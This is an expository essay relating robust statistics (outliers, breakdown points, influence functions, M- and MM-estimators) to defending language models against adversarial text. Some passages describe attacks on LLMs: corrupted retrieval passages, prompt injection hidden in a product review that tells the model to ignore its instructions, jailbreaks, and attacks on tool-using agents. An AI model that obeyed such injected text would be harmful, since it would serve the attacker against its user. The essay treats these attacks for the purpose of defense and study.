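# Robustness and efficiency: what robust statistics says about defending language models against adversarial text

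## What do outliers in data have to do with attacks on language models?

Robust statistics deals with data that may be partly wrong. Its methods reduce or remove the influence of suspicious observations on the result. Its theorems describe how much error these methods can prevent, and how much accuracy they lose when all the observations are sound. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, now face a similar problem. They answer questions and carry out tasks using web pages, emails and documents, some of which may come from a person who wants the result to be wrong. If a designer makes a model rely less on doubtful text, the model will resist some attacks but also lose some true information.

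### Ten readings and ten passages

In 1905 Cushny and Peebles published measurements of how far two drugs prolonged sleep. For ten patients, the extra hours that one drug gave over the other were 4.6, 2.4, 1.8, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0. For decades, textbooks copied these figures as an example of normally distributed data, which follow a bell curve. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, compared ways of summarising them. The mean is 1.58 and the median, the midpoint of the ordered list, is 1.30. Without the 4.6, the mean is 1.24, so one patient raises it by a third of an hour. If a copying mistake had turned 4.6 into 46, the mean would be 5.72 and the median would still be 1.30.

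Nobody can now tell whether the 4.6 was a mistake or came from a patient who slept unusually well. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, distinguished outliers, which are readings abnormally far from the rest, from spurious readings, which are affected by a gross error. Anyone can see an outlier, but whether it is spurious is usually "a matter of conjecture".

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component first fetches the passages most relevant to a question from a document collection. The language model then receives its instruction, the question and the passages as one input and writes an answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, focused on cases such as an attacker planting one of ten passages. If the question is which mountain is the highest in the world, the planted passage might give the answer as Mount Fuji. The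 attacker can write anything in the passage, can put it anywhere in the ranking, and knows the defense in full. In the tests of *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), the share of fooled answers rose from 0.4% with no corrupted passage to 35.7% with one.

An estimator is a rule, such as the mean or the median, that turns data into a guess about an unknown quantity. In a loose sense, a language model that reads ten passages and answers with the name of a mountain is also an estimator.

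### How statisticians describe bad data

Peter Huber introduced the standard description of partly wrong data in 1964. In his contamination model, each observation comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of sound observations, Q is any distribution whatever, and ε is the contamination fraction. Put in words, an observation is good with probability 1 − ε and may be anything with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, one reading in ten is bad on average, though a particular set of ten may contain none or three. The *Lecture Notes* (2019) on robust learning theory set beside this a variant that fixes the number of outliers in advance, which is closer to the case of ten passages with exactly one planted. They also point out that in Huber's model the bad data are independent of the good data, a condition that matters a great deal once the errors are deliberate.

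Hampel gathered reports from engineering, medicine and seismology and concluded that ε, the fraction of wrong values, typically seems to be 5 to 10% in ordinary data sets. Hostile text has no natural rate, because the attacker decides how many pages to plant.

Even a small ε can ruin the mean. Loh (2025) shows in *Short course on robust statistics* that the expected value of a contaminated reading is (1 − ε) times the mean of P plus ε times the mean of Q. Since Q can have any mean, the sample average can be wrong by any amount, and collecting more data from the same contaminated distribution does not help.

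Researchers have applied the mixture to text. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) models writing as a sequence in which each token (a word or piece of a word) depends on a fixed number of tokens before it. Contamination enters token by token and may depend on everything written so far. The goal is to tell machine-written text from human writing after someone has edited it, not to protect a model. But describing an editor requires dropping the assumption of independence, and describing an attacker would too.

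### Downweighting, breakdown and efficiency

Downweighting means giving an item less influence because it looks suspicious or comes from an untrusted source. Rejecting the 4.6 gives it a weight of zero. A 10% trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest tenth of the readings whatever their values, which for the sleep data leaves eight readings with a mean of 1.40. Other methods reduce a reading's weight gradually the farther it is from the rest. Hampel favoured these because a hard cutoff treats a reading as completely good up to a line and completely bad just past it. Text defenses also range from rejecting an item to limiting its influence. A filter that deletes a passage gives it no weight, while a system that counts one vote per passage only caps its influence.

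The breakdown point measures how much corruption an estimator can take before its result becomes worthless. In the version for finite samples that Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, set out, an adversary replaces k of the n readings with any values he likes. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction k/n at which he can push the result arbitrarily far from its original value. One replacement suffices against the mean, so for ten readings its breakdown point is 1/10, and it shrinks towards 0 as the sample grows. Against the median of ten readings he needs five replacements. The figures people usually quote are the limiting ones, 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median. (Loh counts the largest harmless number of replacements instead, which gives 0 and 4/10 for ten readings. The two conventions differ by one reading.)

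Xiang and colleagues similarly count retrieved passages, which they sort into useful ones, malicious ones, and ones that are honest but irrelevant. They argue that a robust answer is possible only when the useful passages outnumber the malicious ones, because otherwise even a human reader could not work out the right answer from the passages alone. On an obscure question, where perhaps two of ten passages are useful, an attacker could therefore prevent a robust answer by planting two passages, which is a fifth of the input and well short of half.

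Efficiency, by contrast, measures how precise an estimator is on clean data. It is the lowest achievable variance divided by the estimator's variance. On large samples of normally distributed data no estimator beats the mean, so the mean has an efficiency of 1. An estimator with an efficiency of 0.95, as several robust ones have, needs about 5% more readings to reach the same precision. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) uses "efficiency" differently, to mean that a little contamination does only a little harm, but here it always refers to clean data.

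### The vocabulary of attacks on text

*PromptLocate* (2025) divides a language model's input into an instruction, such as "summarise these product reviews", and the data it applies to. When the data come from an untrusted source, someone can hide another instruction in them. A malicious reviewer might write that the model should ignore its previous instructions and report that the product is useless, and the summary may then say so regardless of the other reviews. This attack, called prompt injection, places text in a model's input to make the model serve the attacker's aim instead of the user's.

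*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro with the first systematic account of prompt injection, in which the hostile instruction was in the user's input. Later work added indirect prompt injection, where the instruction arrives in third-party content that the system fetches. A grant application is an example, since the applicant writes the document that the model judges. The indirect form most resembles a bad reading in a data set, because the user is honest and only part of the material is hostile.

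A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce content it is meant to refuse. Usage varies, and *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) treats jailbreaking as the result of a successful prompt injection. Distinguishing jailbreaks from prompt injections is useful for the comparison with statistics, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user, and there may be no honest majority of text to rely on.

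The planted passage about Mount Fuji closely resembles a false reading, because it contains a false statement and no instruction. An injected command fits this comparison less well, since a reading in a list of numbers can't contain an instruction to stop computing the mean.

Attacks can do more harm when the model is an agent, a system that acts through tools such as an email account or a bank interface. *AgentDojo* (2024) tests such systems by pairing ordinary user tasks with tasks that an attacker tries to slip in, and it reports three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of paired cases in which it completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of paired cases in which the attacker achieves his goal. AgentDojo sometimes runs several attacks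 on the same case and counts a success if any of them works, which approximates an attacker who picks his best method each time. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reports that success rates for prompt injection fell during 2025, but these rates depend on which attacks the testers tried.

### Rejecting a reading as a kind of insurance

Statisticians argued for more than a century about when it was acceptable to discard a reading. The astronomer Bessel wrote in 1838 that he had never rejected an observation merely because it lay far from the others. From the 1850s on, others proposed formal criteria for rejection. By Anscombe's account, they all used something like a significance test, in which they calculated how improbable such a distant reading would be if nothing had gone wrong, and rejected it if the probability was below a chosen level. The criteria differed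 widely in how often they rejected sound readings, and no one who proposed a criterion explained why its rate was the right one.

Anscombe thought they had asked the wrong question. A chemist who applies a rejection rule every day is not investigating whether bad readings occur. He is already convinced that they sometimes do, and he wants to limit the harm. His rule is therefore like a householder's fire insurance, and the things to ask about it are what the premium is, how much protection it gives in a fire, and how likely a fire is. Anscombe defined the premium as the percentage increase in the variance of the estimate when the rule is in use and all the readings in fact come from one normal distribution. The protection is the reduction in variance, or in mean squared error, when spurious readings are present. (Mean squared error is the average squared distance from the true value, so it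 counts systematic error as well as scatter.)

The simplest rule he studied finds the reading farthest from the mean, drops it if it lies more than C standard deviations away, and averages the rest. He took the standard deviation σ of a single reading as known. For n readings the premium is then roughly

(n/(n − 1)) × [2tφ(t) + α], with t = C√(n/(n − 1)),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and α is the chance that a standard normal variable falls more than t from zero. For ten readings, a premium of 2% puts the cutoff C at about three standard deviations, and the rule then sacrifices about one sound reading in 660.

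How much protection the rule gives in return for the 2% depends on the size of the error. If one of the ten readings is wrong by b standard deviations, the plain mean has an expected squared error of (σ²/n)(1 + b²/n). An error of ten standard deviations therefore makes the expected squared error eleven times what it would be on clean data. The rule almost certainly removes such a reading, which leaves the expected squared error only 11% above the clean figure. It works much less well against smaller errors. A reading that is off by about 3.3 standard deviations has an even chance of being kept. Accidental errors are occasionally about that size, but an attacker who knows the cutoff can aim for it.

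The trade-off also gets worse when the standard deviation has to be estimated from the same suspect data, because an outlier inflates it. In the sleep figures, 4.6 is about two and a half standard deviations from the mean when both are calculated from all ten values, and about five when they are calculated from the other nine. For three readings of unknown variance, Anscombe called the rule "utterly useless and absurd".

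His two quantities apply readily to language models. The premium of a text defense is the utility lost when there is no attack, and its protection is the fall in the attack success rate or the gain in utility under attack. Evaluations already report both. *StepGuard* (2026), which uses a second model to check each of an agent's actions before it reaches the tools, measures attack success and task utility. One of its test sets, AgentDyn, includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent whose defense ignores every instruction in outside text will fail some tasks.

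The conditions Anscombe attached to his analysis fit language models less well. He assumed that whatever spoils one reading leaves its neighbours unaffected, and that spuriousness is uncorrelated with the value the reading would otherwise have had. He noted that this need not be true in practice. It is a fair approximation for fires and copying errors, but someone who plants passages can make several of them agree and can aim them at questions on which honest sources are scarce. Anscombe also left computation out of the premium, which is hard to justify for a defense that runs a large model several times per question. And he considered only impartial rules, which use no prior knowledge of the quantity in question and so cannot prefer either of two readings that disagree badly. A language model that has read about Mount Everest many times in training is better placed to choose between them,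 at least when what it learned is correct.

We can use the insurance comparison to choose which quantities to measure, but not to determine their values. Some limits in robust statistics are theorems about every estimator in a broad class, while others apply only to the median or to one particular cutoff rule, and a better rule can avoid them. We need to know which limits are of the first kind, and whether they still apply when the data are sentences and the errors come from an attacker who has studied the system's defenses.

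## How much accuracy does downweighting cost when nothing is wrong with the data?

When the task is to estimate a single quantity, statisticians can calculate exactly how much accuracy downweighting loses. On large samples of normally distributed readings, the median has 57% more variance than the mean, which loses no accuracy. Other estimators also limit the influence of every reading but add only about 5% to the variance. Theorems by Hampel and Huber establish how much anyone could improve on these estimators.

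### Four ways to treat a distant reading

The mean gives each of the ten sleep readings a weight of one tenth, so each reading shifts the mean in proportion to its distance from the others. Raising the 4.6-hour reading by one hour raises the mean by six minutes, and raising it by two hours raises the mean by twelve.

A distant reading affects the median only through which side of the middle it is on. The 4.6 counts as one reading above the middle, just as the 1.8 does.

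The 10% trimmed mean drops the 4.6, but the reading still has some effect on the result. If that patient had gained 0.5 hours instead, the rule would have dropped the 2.4, and the result would have been 1.16 rather than 1.40. So the trimmed mean also depends on the reading's direction but not on how far out it is. The American statistician John Tukey had learned to treat wild readings this way from his colleague Charles Winsor, who held that the size of such a reading is untrustworthy but its direction deserves attention (Kafadar, 2003, *John Tukey and Robustness*). Tukey thought that dropping readings went too far and proposed replacing each extreme value with the nearest remaining one. According to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, plain trimming later turned out to do what this procedure was meant to do.

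Huber's own estimator belongs to a family called M-estimators. An M-estimator is the value T that makes a total penalty, the sum of ρ(xᵢ − T) over all readings, as small as possible. If the penalty ρ is the squared distance, T is the mean. If it is the plain distance, T is the median. Huber combined them:

ρ(t) = t²/2 for |t| ≤ k, and k|t| − k²/2 for |t| > k.

The cutoff k is in units of the standard deviation of a sound reading. Setting the derivative of the total penalty to zero gives Σψ(xᵢ − T) = 0, where ψ(t) equals t between −k and k and stays at −k or k outside that range. The solution T is a weighted mean in which a reading within k of T has full weight and a reading at a greater distance d has weight k/d.

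For the sleep data, we first need a measure of spread that the 4.6 cannot inflate. The median distance of the readings from their median is 0.4 hours. Multiplying this by 1.483, which makes it agree with the standard deviation on normal data, gives 0.59. With k = 1.5, the cutoff is 0.89 hours and the estimate is 1.38, which matches the figure Hampel reports for a variant of this method. Seven readings keep full weight, while the 2.4 gets a weight of 0.88, the 0 gets 0.64 and the 4.6 gets 0.28. If a copying error turned the 4.6 into 46, its weight would fall to 0.02 and the estimate would still be 1.38.

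We can't tell from these ten readings how much accuracy downweighting loses on clean data, because one of them is a conspicuous outlier. Downweighting seems to lose no accuracy on this sample. Hampel's 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.70 to 2.46 hours, while the one for the 20% trimmed mean runs from 0.87 to 1.79 and is about half as long. To measure the loss on clean data, we need to know how the estimators behave on a whole distribution of sound readings.

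### The influence function

Tukey measured the pull of a reading by adding it to a sample and multiplying the change in the estimate by the new sample size. Adding the 4.6 to the other nine sleep readings moves the mean from 1.24 to 1.58. Ten times that change is 3.36, the distance from 1.24 to 4.6.

Hampel's influence function does the same for an entire distribution F. Write T(F) for the value that an estimator approaches when it has unlimited readings from F. Now replace a small share t of F with readings that all equal x, divide the change in the estimate by t, and let t shrink to zero:

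IF(x) = lim [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t,

where Δₓ is the distribution that puts everything at x. This is Huber's contamination model with a tiny ε and all the bad readings in one place. If a small fraction ε of the readings sits at x, the estimate moves by about ε times IF(x).

When F is the standard normal distribution, the influence function of the mean is IF(x) = x. For the median it is √(π/2), about 1.25, for every positive x, and about −1.25 for every negative x. For an M-estimator it is ψ(x) divided by the average of ψ′, the slope of ψ. For Huber's estimator that average is 2Φ(k) − 1, the probability that a sound reading falls within the cutoff k, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Huber's influence function rises in a straight line from −k to k and is flat outside that range. The 10% trimmed mean has the same influence function as Huber's estimator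 with k = 1.28, the value that a tenth of normal readings exceed.

The gross-error sensitivity, γ*, is the largest absolute value of the influence function. It is infinite for the mean, 1.25 for the median, and k/(2Φ(k) − 1) for Huber's estimator, or 1.64 at k = 1.345. So one bad reading in a hundred, placed where it does the most damage, shifts Huber's estimate by about 0.016 standard deviations and the median by about 0.013.

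The approximation gets worse as ε grows. A rule of thumb in Loh's notes is that it tends to be quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to half of it. If a tenth of the readings lie far out on one side, the median moves by 0.140 standard deviations, while the influence function predicts 0.125.

### The exchange between sensitivity and efficiency

The influence function also gives an estimator's precision. For large n, the variance of the estimate is the average of IF(x)² over the distribution of the readings, divided by n. For an M-estimator with a symmetric penalty and symmetrically distributed readings, this average is E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])². The mean has a value of 1 on standard normal data, so the efficiency of Huber's estimator is the inverse of this expression:

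efficiency(k) = (2Φ(k) − 1)² / [2Φ(k) − 1 − 2kφ(k) + 2k²(1 − Φ(k))],

where φ is again the normal density. At k = 1.345 the top of the fraction is 0.675 and the bottom is 0.710, which gives 95%.

| Cutoff k | Efficiency on clean normal data | Extra variance (premium) | Gross-error sensitivity γ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 63.7% | 57.1% | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 79.2% | 26.3% | 1.31 |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 10.7% | 1.46 |
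| 1.345 | 95.0% | 5.3% | 1.64 |
| 1.5 | 96.4% | 3.7% | 1.73 |
| 2.0 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.10 |
| ∞ (mean) | 100% | 0% | ∞ |

A cutoff of two standard deviations lowers the sensitivity from infinity to 2.10 and adds only 1% to the variance. Going further, from k = 1.345 to the median, lowers the sensitivity only from 1.64 to 1.25 but raises the extra variance from 5% to 57%. The median is an extreme choice, and someone who wants only to keep single readings from ruining the result need not accept its poor efficiency.

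These figures are for large samples, but they are a fair guide to small ones too. In a simulation from Binghamton University with 10,000 samples of 20 normally distributed readings, the median had an efficiency of 69%, compared with its large-sample figure of 64%. Tukey thought that users could treat all efficiencies between 90% and 100% as nearly the same, and that only people who design estimators should worry about half a percent.

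### Tukey's contaminated normal

The mean is 100% efficient only when the readings are exactly normal. In 1960 Tukey tested how sensitive its efficiency is to this assumption by mixing a standard normal distribution with a small fraction ε of readings from a normal distribution with the same centre and three times the standard deviation. These wide readings are fairly mild errors. More than a third of them fall within 1.5 units of the centre, where nobody could tell them from sound readings.

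The wide readings have a variance of 9, so n times the variance of the mean is (1 − ε) + 9ε, or 1 + 8ε. For the median, n times the variance is 1/(4f(0)²), where f(0) is the density of the readings at the centre. The wide component is a third as dense at the centre as the narrow one, so f(0) is φ(0)(1 − 2ε/3), and n times the median's variance is (π/2)/(1 − 2ε/3)².

| Share of wide readings ε | Mean | Median | Huber, k = 1.345 |
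|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 1.08 | 1.59 | 1.08 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.17 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| 20% | 2.60 | 2.09 | 1.60 |

(Each entry is n times the variance of the estimate for large n.)

The mean and the median have equal variance when about 10% of the readings are wide. Hampel puts the mean slightly behind at 10%, but by these formulas the two are equal at 10.06%. Huber's estimator has a lower variance than the mean once more than about 0.9% of the readings are wide, or one in 110. At 10%, its variance is 28% lower than that of the mean or the median, and close to the lowest any estimator could reach on this mixture, which is about 1.26. A mean that trims 6% from each end also does well, with an efficiency that Hampel gives as above about 95% for every ε from 0 to 10%.

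Measures of spread are even more fragile. In a 1920 dispute with the astronomer Arthur Eddington, R. A. Fisher pointed out that the average absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation on normal data. On Tukey's mixture, the average absolute deviation becomes more efficient once about two readings in a thousand (0.18%) come from the wider distribution. Kafadar notes that Tukey printed a figure ten times as large, which Huber later corrected.

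Tukey argued that statisticians should worry most about departures from normality too slight to notice, since anyone would notice gross ones. Harold Jeffreys found such departures in careful measurements. He analysed nine long series of observations and concluded that their errors followed t-distributions with 5 to 9 degrees of freedom, which have somewhat longer tails than the normal. Hampel calculated that the mean is only 80 to 93% efficient on such data. The 5% efficiency loss for Huber's estimator assumes exactly normal errors, which real measurements seldom have, so the loss in the table probably overstates what a user would lose in practice.

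### The least that a limit on influence can cost

Hampel proved that no choice of ψ can give a sensitivity of 1.64 with less than 5% extra variance. He looked for the estimator with the smallest variance on clean data among those whose gross-error sensitivity stays below a chosen bound c.

For normal data, no usable estimator has a lower sensitivity γ* than the median. If every sound reading shifts by a small amount, a usable estimate must shift by the same amount, which requires the average of x·IF(x) to be 1. Since |IF(x)| never exceeds γ*, that average is at most γ* times the average of |x|, and the average of |x| is √(2/π). So γ* must be at least √(π/2), or about 1.25, which is the median's sensitivity.

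For a bound c above 1.25, pick any number a and expand the average squared gap between the influence function and the straight line ax:

E[(IF(X) − aX)²] = E[IF(X)²] − 2a + a².

Once a is fixed, the last two terms are constants, so minimizing the variance E[IF²] means bringing the influence function as close as possible to the line while keeping it between −c and c. The closest such function follows the line until it reaches c or −c and then stays flat. With a = 1/(2Φ(k) − 1) and c = ka, this function also meets the shift condition and is the influence function of Huber's estimator.

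The table of cutoffs therefore gives the smallest variance an M-estimator can have at each limit on influence. On clean normal data, an M-estimator that limits every reading's influence to 1.64 has at least 5.3% more variance than the mean, and one that limits it to 1.46 has at least 10.7% more. The trimmed mean has the same influence function as the estimators in the table, so it achieves the same minimum. The theorem assumes that the sound readings follow the normal distribution exactly with a known standard deviation, that the sample is large and that the contamination is vanishingly small. Loh gives a version for other families of distributions, where the best choice is again to clip the influence function of the most efficient estimator, after a small shift if the family is not symmetric.

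Hampel's theorem concerns only the largest influence that any one reading can have. Huber's estimator gives every reading past the cutoff the same amount of influence, whether it is 5 standard deviations out or 500. In the gradual methods that Hampel favoured, ψ falls back to zero, so very distant readings have no influence. At a given sensitivity, these methods can't be more efficient than Huber's estimator on clean normal data, but one that Hampel designed still has an efficiency of about 95%.

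A group that included Huber, Hampel and Tukey compared such methods in a large simulation study at Princeton in 1970 and 1971. When very distant outliers could occur, estimators of Huber's kind did well but were unnecessarily less efficient than estimators that give distant readings no weight. A follow-up study added fixed rejection rules, which did about as well as the other methods when the bad readings were distant and clearly separate from the rest. They did considerably worse when the distribution only had somewhat more readings at moderate distances than a normal distribution.

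### Huber's minimax theorem

Huber's theorem of 1964 concerns a substantial share of bad readings instead of a vanishing one. It treats estimation as a contest. A statistician chooses an estimator, and an opponent who knows the choice picks the distribution Q of the bad readings, which make up a known fraction ε, so as to make the variance as large as possible. Against the mean the opponent can make it infinite. Huber found the estimator for which the worst case is least bad, and it is the one with the clipped ψ. The best cutoff is the solution of

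2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε).

This gives k = 1.95 for ε = 1%, 1.40 for 5% and 1.14 for 10%. The opponent does the most damage by putting all the bad readings beyond the cutoff, where each has the full pull k and adds nothing to the slope of ψ. One such choice produces a distribution that is normal in the middle and has exponential tails. Huber's estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator for this distribution, so no other estimator has a smaller variance there in large samples. Its variance is no larger on any other distribution the opponent could choose. Therefore, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

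The theorem proves a loss of precision under contamination. With 5% bad readings, we can't guarantee that n times the variance stays below 1.26, and with 10% the figure is 1.49. The median's worst case at 10% is 1.94.

The theorem does not set a minimum on how much downweighting raises the variance on clean data. At ε = 10%, the minimax cutoff of k = 1.14 raises it by 8.1%. A cutoff of k = 1.345 raises it by only 5.3%, and its worst-case variance is 1.50 rather than 1.49. The minimax cutoff therefore gives almost no extra protection, though it adds about one and a half times as much variance on clean data.

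Some of Huber's assumptions are easier to relax than others. He assumed a large sample, but this is not essential, because he later derived the same estimator from a finite-sample argument about confidence intervals. He also assumed that the standard deviation of the sound readings is known. Lecture slides from UBC (2015) credit Li and Zamar with solving, in 1991, the case where it has to be estimated from the data.

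Huber's most important assumption for deliberate corruption is symmetry. He required the bad readings to fall equally on both sides of the true value, so that they add scatter to the estimate without pulling it in either direction. According to the UBC slides, this removes bias from the problem and seriously limits where the result applies in practice. An opponent who could put all the bad readings on one side would do so. With 10% of the readings far out to the right, the median settles 0.14 standard deviations too high, and beyond about 100 readings this error is larger than the random scatter. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) drops the symmetry assumption and looks for the M-estimators that minimise combinations of variance and bias.

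## Does a high breakdown point always cost efficiency?

When estimating a single quantity, a high breakdown point requires giving up very little efficiency. Huber's 95% efficient estimator, with spread measured by the median distance from the median, breaks down only when half of the readings are bad. It is harder to get both properties when fitting a line. The first methods that could tolerate almost 50% bad readings were very inefficient, and one class of them can never be much more efficient. Later estimators combined a breakdown point of 1/2 with an efficiency close to 1, but they can still be badly wrong when far fewer than half of the readings are bad.

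### Fitting a line when half the data may be bad

In linear regression, each reading has a response y and a list of predictors x, and the statistician chooses coefficients β to bring x·β close to y. Least squares minimises the sum of the squared residuals, where a residual is the gap between y and x·β. Replacing the square with Huber's penalty protects the fit against a wild y but not a wild x, because a reading's pull on the coefficients is ψ of its residual multiplied by x. One reading with a huge x can shift the coefficients by any amount, so Huber's estimator has a breakdown point of at most 1/n in regression, as Sun, Mao and Zhou (2021) note in *Adaptive Capped Least Squares*.

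Least median of squares, which Hampel described in 1975 and Peter Rousseeuw developed in 1984, picks the line with the smallest median squared residual. It still works when almost 50% of the readings are bad. But its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size instead of the square root, so its efficiency approaches zero as the sample grows. Least trimmed squares, which minimizes the sum of the smaller half of the squared residuals, has an efficiency of 7%.

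Rousseeuw and Víctor Yohai proposed S-estimators in 1984 as a smoother alternative. For each candidate line, the method calculates a robust measure s of how widely the residuals r spread, and it chooses the line with the smallest s. The value of s is the solution of

average of ρ(rᵢ/s) = b,

where b is the average of ρ over a standard normal distribution. The usual penalty is Tukey's bisquare,

ρ(u) = (c²/6)[1 − (1 − u²/c²)³] for |u| ≤ c, and c²/6 for |u| > c.

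A reading adds at most c²/6 to the total, however wild it is. If b is half of c²/6, bad readings that make up less than half of the data can't produce the whole average alone, so s stays finite. A cutoff of c = 1.547 achieves this. The efficiency follows from the same formula as for other M-estimators.

| Breakdown point | Cutoff c | Efficiency on clean normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.547 | 28.7% |
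| 40% | 1.988 | 46.2% |
| 30% | 2.560 | 66.1% |
| 25% | 2.937 | 75.9% |
| 20% | 3.420 | 84.7% |
| 12% | 4.685 | 95.0% |

The loss is so large because a low cutoff gives little or no weight to many sound readings. A reading with standardised residual u gets the weight (1 − u²/c²)² if |u| is below the cutoff c, and zero otherwise. At c = 1.547, a sound reading one standard deviation from the line has a weight of only 0.34, and 12% of sound readings have no weight. At c = 4.685, a reading one standard deviation away has a weight of 0.91.

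In regression, a better penalty than the bisquare hardly improves an S-estimator's efficiency. *On the optimality of S-estimators* (Hössjer, 1992) finds the most efficient penalty for each breakdown point, and at 50% with normal errors it reaches only 33%. When the task is to find the centre of a cloud of points in two or more dimensions, however, *On the Optimality of Multivariate S-Estimators* (Croux, Dehon and Yadine, 2010) shows that an S-estimator with a 50% breakdown point can come as close to full efficiency as one likes. In three dimensions the bisquare gives 72%, and one of the paper's penalties gives 99%. (For one dimension the paper puts the bisquare at 25%, but the formula gives 28.7%.) The paper's high-efficiency penalties give no weight to points extremely close to the centre and rise steeply just outside that region, so a tiny shift in one central point can change the result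 disproportionately.

### Yohai's two cutoffs

An S-estimator uses a single cutoff, which has to be low so that bad readings can't inflate the spread, but high so that sound readings keep their weight. Yohai's MM-estimator, introduced in 1987, uses a separate cutoff for each purpose. Lopuhaä (2023) describes the stages in *Highly Efficient Estimators with High Breakdown Point for Linear Models*. The statistician starts from a line with a high breakdown point, such as an S-estimate, and calculates the spread s of its residuals with the low cutoff, 1.547. The statistician then holds s fixed and looks for the line that minimises the total bisquare penalty with a higher cutoff. With a cutoff of 4.685, the final line has 95% efficiency and still has a 50% breakdown point.

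The higher cutoff does not lower the breakdown point. When both penalties are rescaled to level off at 1, the one with the higher cutoff is never larger than the other, which averages 1/2 at the starting line by the definition of s. The new penalty therefore averages at most 1/2 at the starting line, and also at the final line, which minimises it. A line that had moved arbitrarily far away would miss nearly all the sound readings, and each of those would receive the full penalty of 1. If sound readings make up more than half of the data, the average would exceed 1/2, so the final line cannot have moved that far. The proof requires a line that minimises the average penalty. Lopuhaä warns that a line that only sets the derivative to zero may have a much lower breakdown point.

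### Full efficiency with a breakdown point of one half

Ten years before Yohai, Rudolf Beran found a method that loses no efficiency in large samples from the assumed model. The statistician smooths the data into a density g and picks the model density f with the smallest Hellinger distance from it, the integral of (√f − √g)². Minimising this distance is the same as maximising the overlap ∫√(fg). If a fraction ε of the data comes from a distribution far from the rest, the overlap is about √(1 − ε) at the true parameter and at most √ε at a parameter that fits only the bad data. The true parameter therefore has the larger overlap as long as ε is below 1/2.

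This is consistent with Hampel's theorem that limiting the influence of each reading reduces efficiency, because for the mean of a normal distribution, Beran's estimator has the same unbounded influence function as the ordinary mean. The influence function describes only the effect of a vanishing ε. If ε stays fixed and the bad readings move far away, their effect on Beran's estimator eventually disappears. *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (Roy, Basu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1994 on a family of estimators that share one influence function but differ strikingly in robustness. Hampel's theorem therefore shows that low sensitivity reduces efficiency, but not that a high breakdown point does.

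Sun and colleagues reach full efficiency in regression with a simpler method. Their penalty on a residual r is r²/2 up to a cutoff τ and constant beyond it, and τ grows with the sample size. Because τ is finite for any given sample, a sufficiently extreme reading has no effect, and the breakdown point approaches the highest possible value. As the sample grows, the method turns into least squares and becomes fully efficient. They explain that a high breakdown point and full efficiency need not conflict, because breakdown is a property of a finite sample and efficiency is a property of the limit as the sample grows.

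### Errors below the breakdown point

A breakdown point of 1/2 guarantees only that the error stays finite when fewer than half of the readings are bad, and the error may still be very large. For example, the capped penalty of Sun and colleagues can be applied to a single quantity with τ set to ten standard deviations. If a tenth of the readings sit 10.5 standard deviations to the right, including them gives a lower total penalty than rejecting them, and the estimate moves by 1.05 standard deviations. The median would move by 0.14. In general the worst shift is about ετ/√(1 − ε), so it grows without limit as τ grows, while the breakdown point remains 1/2.

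In *High finite-sample efficiency and robustness based on distance-constrained maximum likelihood* (2013), Maronna and Yohai measured such errors in simulations. They placed all the bad readings at one point with an unusual x, varied its y to find the most harmful position, and recorded the mean squared error of the coefficients. They tested the S-estimator, an MM-estimator tuned to 85% efficiency, and two fully efficient estimators, one published by Gervini and Yohai in 2002 and the other by Bondell and Stefanski in 2013.

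They also tested their own new estimator, which uses the least-squares fit when it is close to the MM fit. When the two are far apart, it moves a limited distance from the MM fit towards least squares. With p predictors and n readings, this distance is √(0.3p/n) residual standard deviations, or 0.12 for 10 predictors and 200 readings. The table gives their results for that case.

| Estimator | Efficiency on clean data | Worst error, 10% bad | Worst error, 20% bad |
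|---|---|---|---|
| S-estimator | 25% | 0.97 | 3.55 |
| MM-estimator | 81% | 0.54 | 2.47 |
| Gervini and Yohai | 89% | 0.48 | 2.32 |
| Maronna and Yohai | 99% | 0.46 | 2.27 |
| Bondell and Stefanski | 99.9% | 1.53 | 8.70 |

(The efficiencies are the lowest over five distributions of the predictors. The errors are for normal predictors.)

In the first four rows, efficiency and protection improve together. The S-estimator is worse than the MM-estimator in every column, so its low efficiency brings no extra protection in this test. The trade-off appears only in the last row, where less than one additional percentage point of efficiency comes with more than three times the error. Even the best estimator in the table does much worse on contaminated data than on clean data. Least squares on 200 clean readings has a mean squared error of about 0.06. The error of Maronna and Yohai's estimator is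 about eight times that with 10% bad readings and almost forty times that with 20%, though both levels are far below the breakdown point.

The wider cutoff of an MM-estimator gives moderately bad readings more weight. Maronna and Yohai chose 85% efficiency because, with normal predictors, the worst-case bias is then no larger than that of the S-estimator. Tuning the estimator to 95% keeps the breakdown point but gives those readings even more weight.

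Efficiency can also fall well below its nominal value in small samples. With 25 readings and 5 predictors, the MM-estimator reaches 65% instead of 85%, and the Gervini–Yohai estimator reaches 66% instead of 100%. Maronna and Yohai's estimator reaches 84%.

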